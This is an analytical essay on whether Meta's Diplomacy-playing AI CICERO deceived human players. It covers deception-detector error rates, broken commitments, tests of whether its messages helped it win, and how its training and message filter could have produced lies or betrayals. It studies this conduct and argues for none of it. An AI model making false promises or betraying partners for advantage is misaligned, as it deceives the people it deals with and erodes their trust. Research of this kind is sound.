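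The detector also made many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts judged 28 to be deceptive. The detector caught 20 of these, a recall of 0.71, but flagged 19 others, so its precision was only 0.51. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if its unit was forced out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. If the errors were equally common for people and for CICERO, correcting for them would lower all four rates by a little over a quarter and leave their order unchanged. But the error rates may have differed, since CICERO and people write differently.

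The program checked only for specific moves and only as far back as the previous message. It therefore missed false offers of an alliance and schemes that took a long conversation to set up. Of the cases Park and colleagues describe, it could have caught the promise to support England in the North Sea if CICERO didn't order the support. It might have caught the demilitarized zone agreement if French units entered the zone that turn. It would have missed the agreement not to attack Russia, which covered several turns, and the excuse about a girlfriend.

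A broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie, either. People in these games labeled each message they sent as true, false or neutral. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had labeled only three of those false. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labeled the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Some senders probably meant what they said and changed their plans later, which is also how Meta explains CICERO's broken promises.

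CICERO's messages had no such labels. The researchers logged its intents, but they used them to measure persuasion and didn't report whether each message matched the plan behind it. The 53 broken commitments to people could therefore include changes of plan, parsing errors and premeditated deception in any proportion.

People had a much worse impression of CICERO than these counts suggest. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. People also became fairly good at telling which players were bots, so they may have distrusted CICERO because it was a bot.

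Its messages may also have seemed false because they made little sense. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee (*Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024) that what CICERO says over a game is "garbage" and doesn't reflect what it is doing. The claim that its messages don't reflect its actions goes further than the team's own measurements, in which few messages contradicted CICERO's moves. But a vague or irrelevant message can fail to reflect a plan without contradicting it.

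People lied to CICERO more than to one another. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all human messages. The researchers think people lied to CICERO more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

### Whether talking won games

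If CICERO's wins depended on deception, it should do worse when its messages carry no meaning. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games in which copies of CICERO played all seven countries. In each game, only three randomly chosen copies could send messages. Those three wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through, and in the last 60 the recipients got random messages from old human games instead.

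Messages about moves helped their senders most, but they added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from -0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. An average player has 4.9 centers, so the interval doesn't rule out a useful effect, but the experiment provides no evidence that the content of CICERO's messages mattered much.

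This doesn't settle what happened against people, because copies of CICERO react little to what others say. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in games between one agent and six copies of another. When a lone CICERO sent about four times as many messages to six other CICEROs, its score went from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error. Against six "imitation agents", which copied likely human moves and messages without planning, the extra messages raised CICERO's score from 32% to 50%.

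The extra messages helped even when they didn't follow a plan. When the team removed the intents and filters, CICERO scored 35.5% against the imitation agents, slightly more than before. These agents had learned from human games that players who send many friendly messages tend to be friendly, so they were easy to exploit. People are harder to fool, but they probably respond to conversation more than CICERO does.

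Playing without conversation was a disadvantage even against copies of CICERO. An agent that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5% against six CICEROs, below the equal share of 14.3%. Random messages are therefore not a good stand-in for silence, and the 180 games can't show that CICERO would do as well without any conversation.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared CICERO's orders in league games with people with those it would have submitted before anyone spoke. CICERO and another player successfully coordinated 2.6 moves a game through support, up from 2.1 without conversation. Human players coordinated 3.5. So talking helped CICERO cooperate, but the comparison doesn't show whether lying helped it too.

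In the 24 games, people entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and the researchers counted them as persuaded if they switched to a move that another player had suggested. CICERO's suggestions persuaded people 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Distrust of bots may explain part of the gap.

However, this measure misses the kind of lie that Park and colleagues found most serious. If CICERO falsely promises to defend England and England leaves its fleet where it was, the lie has worked by preventing a change. The researchers' definition would not count it as persuasion because England has not adopted a new move.

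May told Lee that CICERO is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows which moves to make. Meta's tests support this. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the position values learned in self-play with values learned only from human games, CICERO's score against six normal copies fell from 14.3% to 8.2%, a larger drop than the silent agent's.

The evidence therefore suggests that CICERO won mainly through strategy, though a lie could still have decided a particular game. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 more games in which CICERO could send people only information about moves. These would be a better test than games among copies of CICERO, but they would measure the value of talking freely rather than the value of lying.

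### What Meta set and what CICERO learned

Meta set CICERO's aims, which were to score well without straying far from human play and to base its messages on its current plan. CICERO then learned from human games which moves and messages are likely, and from self-play how valuable each position is.

Self-play contained no dialogue, because simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used a model of which moves people tend to make together. If France and Germany often attack together in some position, the model predicts a joint attack without any record of what they said to arrange it. Copies of CICERO never lied to each other during this training, so lying was never rewarded or punished. The team trained the dialogue model separately to predict what people had written, and winning or losing games had no effect on it. CICERO therefore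 can't have learned by trial and error that lying to people wins games.

CICERO could have learned that betrayal wins supply centers. If a copy playing Austria attacks across a neighbor's thinly guarded border and gains two centers, self-play will tend to raise the value of similar positions. The penalty for straying from human play won't prevent this if people often attack in such positions too. Vice reported that people found an early version of CICERO, developed from games without conversation, so ruthless that it was hard to work with.

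CICERO can betray a partner in this way without sending a false message. It can make an agreement that matches its plan for the current turn, and the partner can still lose units a game year later because they trusted CICERO.

The score could influence what CICERO said through the value-based filter, which dropped messages likely to provoke a harmful response. Bakhtin and colleagues write that their filters choose messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". They designed the filter to do this, although it relied on learned predictions of how people respond to messages. If CICERO tended to send messages that created useful false beliefs, the filter is the most likely cause. The dialogue model had learned from people who bluff and make excuses, so it could also have produced deceptive messages by imitation, whether or not they helped CICERO win.

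### Competing explanations

Park and colleagues present CICERO as a system that learned to deceive despite its developers' efforts to make it honest. That fairly describes what CICERO picked up from human messages, but it is misleading if it suggests that training rewarded deceptive messages, because training rewarded only CICERO's moves.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued soon after CICERO's release that a system can be deceptive even if each of its parts is honest. CICERO might promise only what it plans to do, yet favor plans that later give it a chance to betray someone. Gwern compared this to a person who sincerely promises not to steal something and later gives in to temptation. People who deceive themselves in this way can be more convincing than ordinary liars.

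Part of this argument rests on Gwern's mistaken belief that Meta had trained CICERO as a single system, which could learn which statements eventually lead to better results. The value function received no messages as input, so it could not learn this. But the argument still applies to moves. CICERO might prefer a mutual withdrawal from a border because the resulting position is valuable, and the position might be valuable partly because the neighbor is now exposed. Researchers could test this by checking whether CICERO's agreements left its partners more exposed than similar agreements between people did.

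The LessWrong critic of CICERO's changing plans instead blames the honesty rule, arguing that Meta gave CICERO a precise goal, winning, and a vague rule against lying, and that CICERO exploited the vagueness. The rule was loose, but the claim that CICERO exploited it is harder to justify. A system exploits a loose rule when it uses a loophole found through training or search to score better. Meta designed CICERO to replan from the start, and self-play involved no promises that CICERO could have learned to evade.

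The critic also argues that because CICERO won so often, its mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best one. This doesn't follow, because CICERO could have won through its moves despite using conversation poorly, and the later measurements suggest it did.

Adam Lerer, one of CICERO's developers, gave a more practical reason for its honesty, writing that the team had "abandoned" deception partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would damage future cooperation. This implies the team had at least considered letting it lie. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* goes further, reporting that early versions were outright deceptive and that researchers added filters to make CICERO lie less.

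Lerer's explanation fits the design well, since a planner that doesn't account for lost trust will lie too often unless a rule prevents it. But if this was the main reason for the rule, a planner that could estimate that loss might do better with a few well-chosen lies.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár et al., 2022) describes DeepMind agents that made formal agreements about moves instead of chatting in English. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over trusting partners. That advantage shrank dramatically when the other agents punished them, and communication became mostly truthful. CICERO's self-play had no agreements to break, so it could not teach CICERO that breaking them can bring an advantage or lead to punishment.

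*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's learned value function to warn human players about offers that are too good to be true. The same function could in principle help an agent find offers that would hurt whoever accepted them. CICERO had therefore learned something useful for judging deceptive proposals, though it had never practiced making them.

Andrew Goff believes that honesty worked better. He told Vice that as CICERO became more truthful, it became more likely to reveal an attack to its victim, but its performance still improved. According to Goff, this is because a player who admits to attacking is more believable when they promise not to attack. This could be true even though CICERO's planner ignored trust, because its human opponents still considered whether to trust it.

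Goff's account is hard to check. Meta published no comparison of an honest CICERO and a lying one in games against people, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that many more tests with people were impractical. In the games against imitation agents, removing the link between messages and plans did not lower CICERO's score. Goff also leaves out the value-based filter when he says that CICERO learned on its own not to volunteer information.

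On Reddit, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, Goff added that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, and that the team could see it meant its messages when it sent them. This evidence is first-hand, since the developers could inspect the intents, but it is a general impression, not a count.

Goff's argument about trust should also apply least at the end of a game. The league's games were anonymous, so a liar's reputation would rarely follow them into the next one, and CICERO would lose almost nothing by making a false promise on the last turn. If deception helped it win, the evidence should be clearest in the final turns, but neither Meta nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report whether it broke more promises then.
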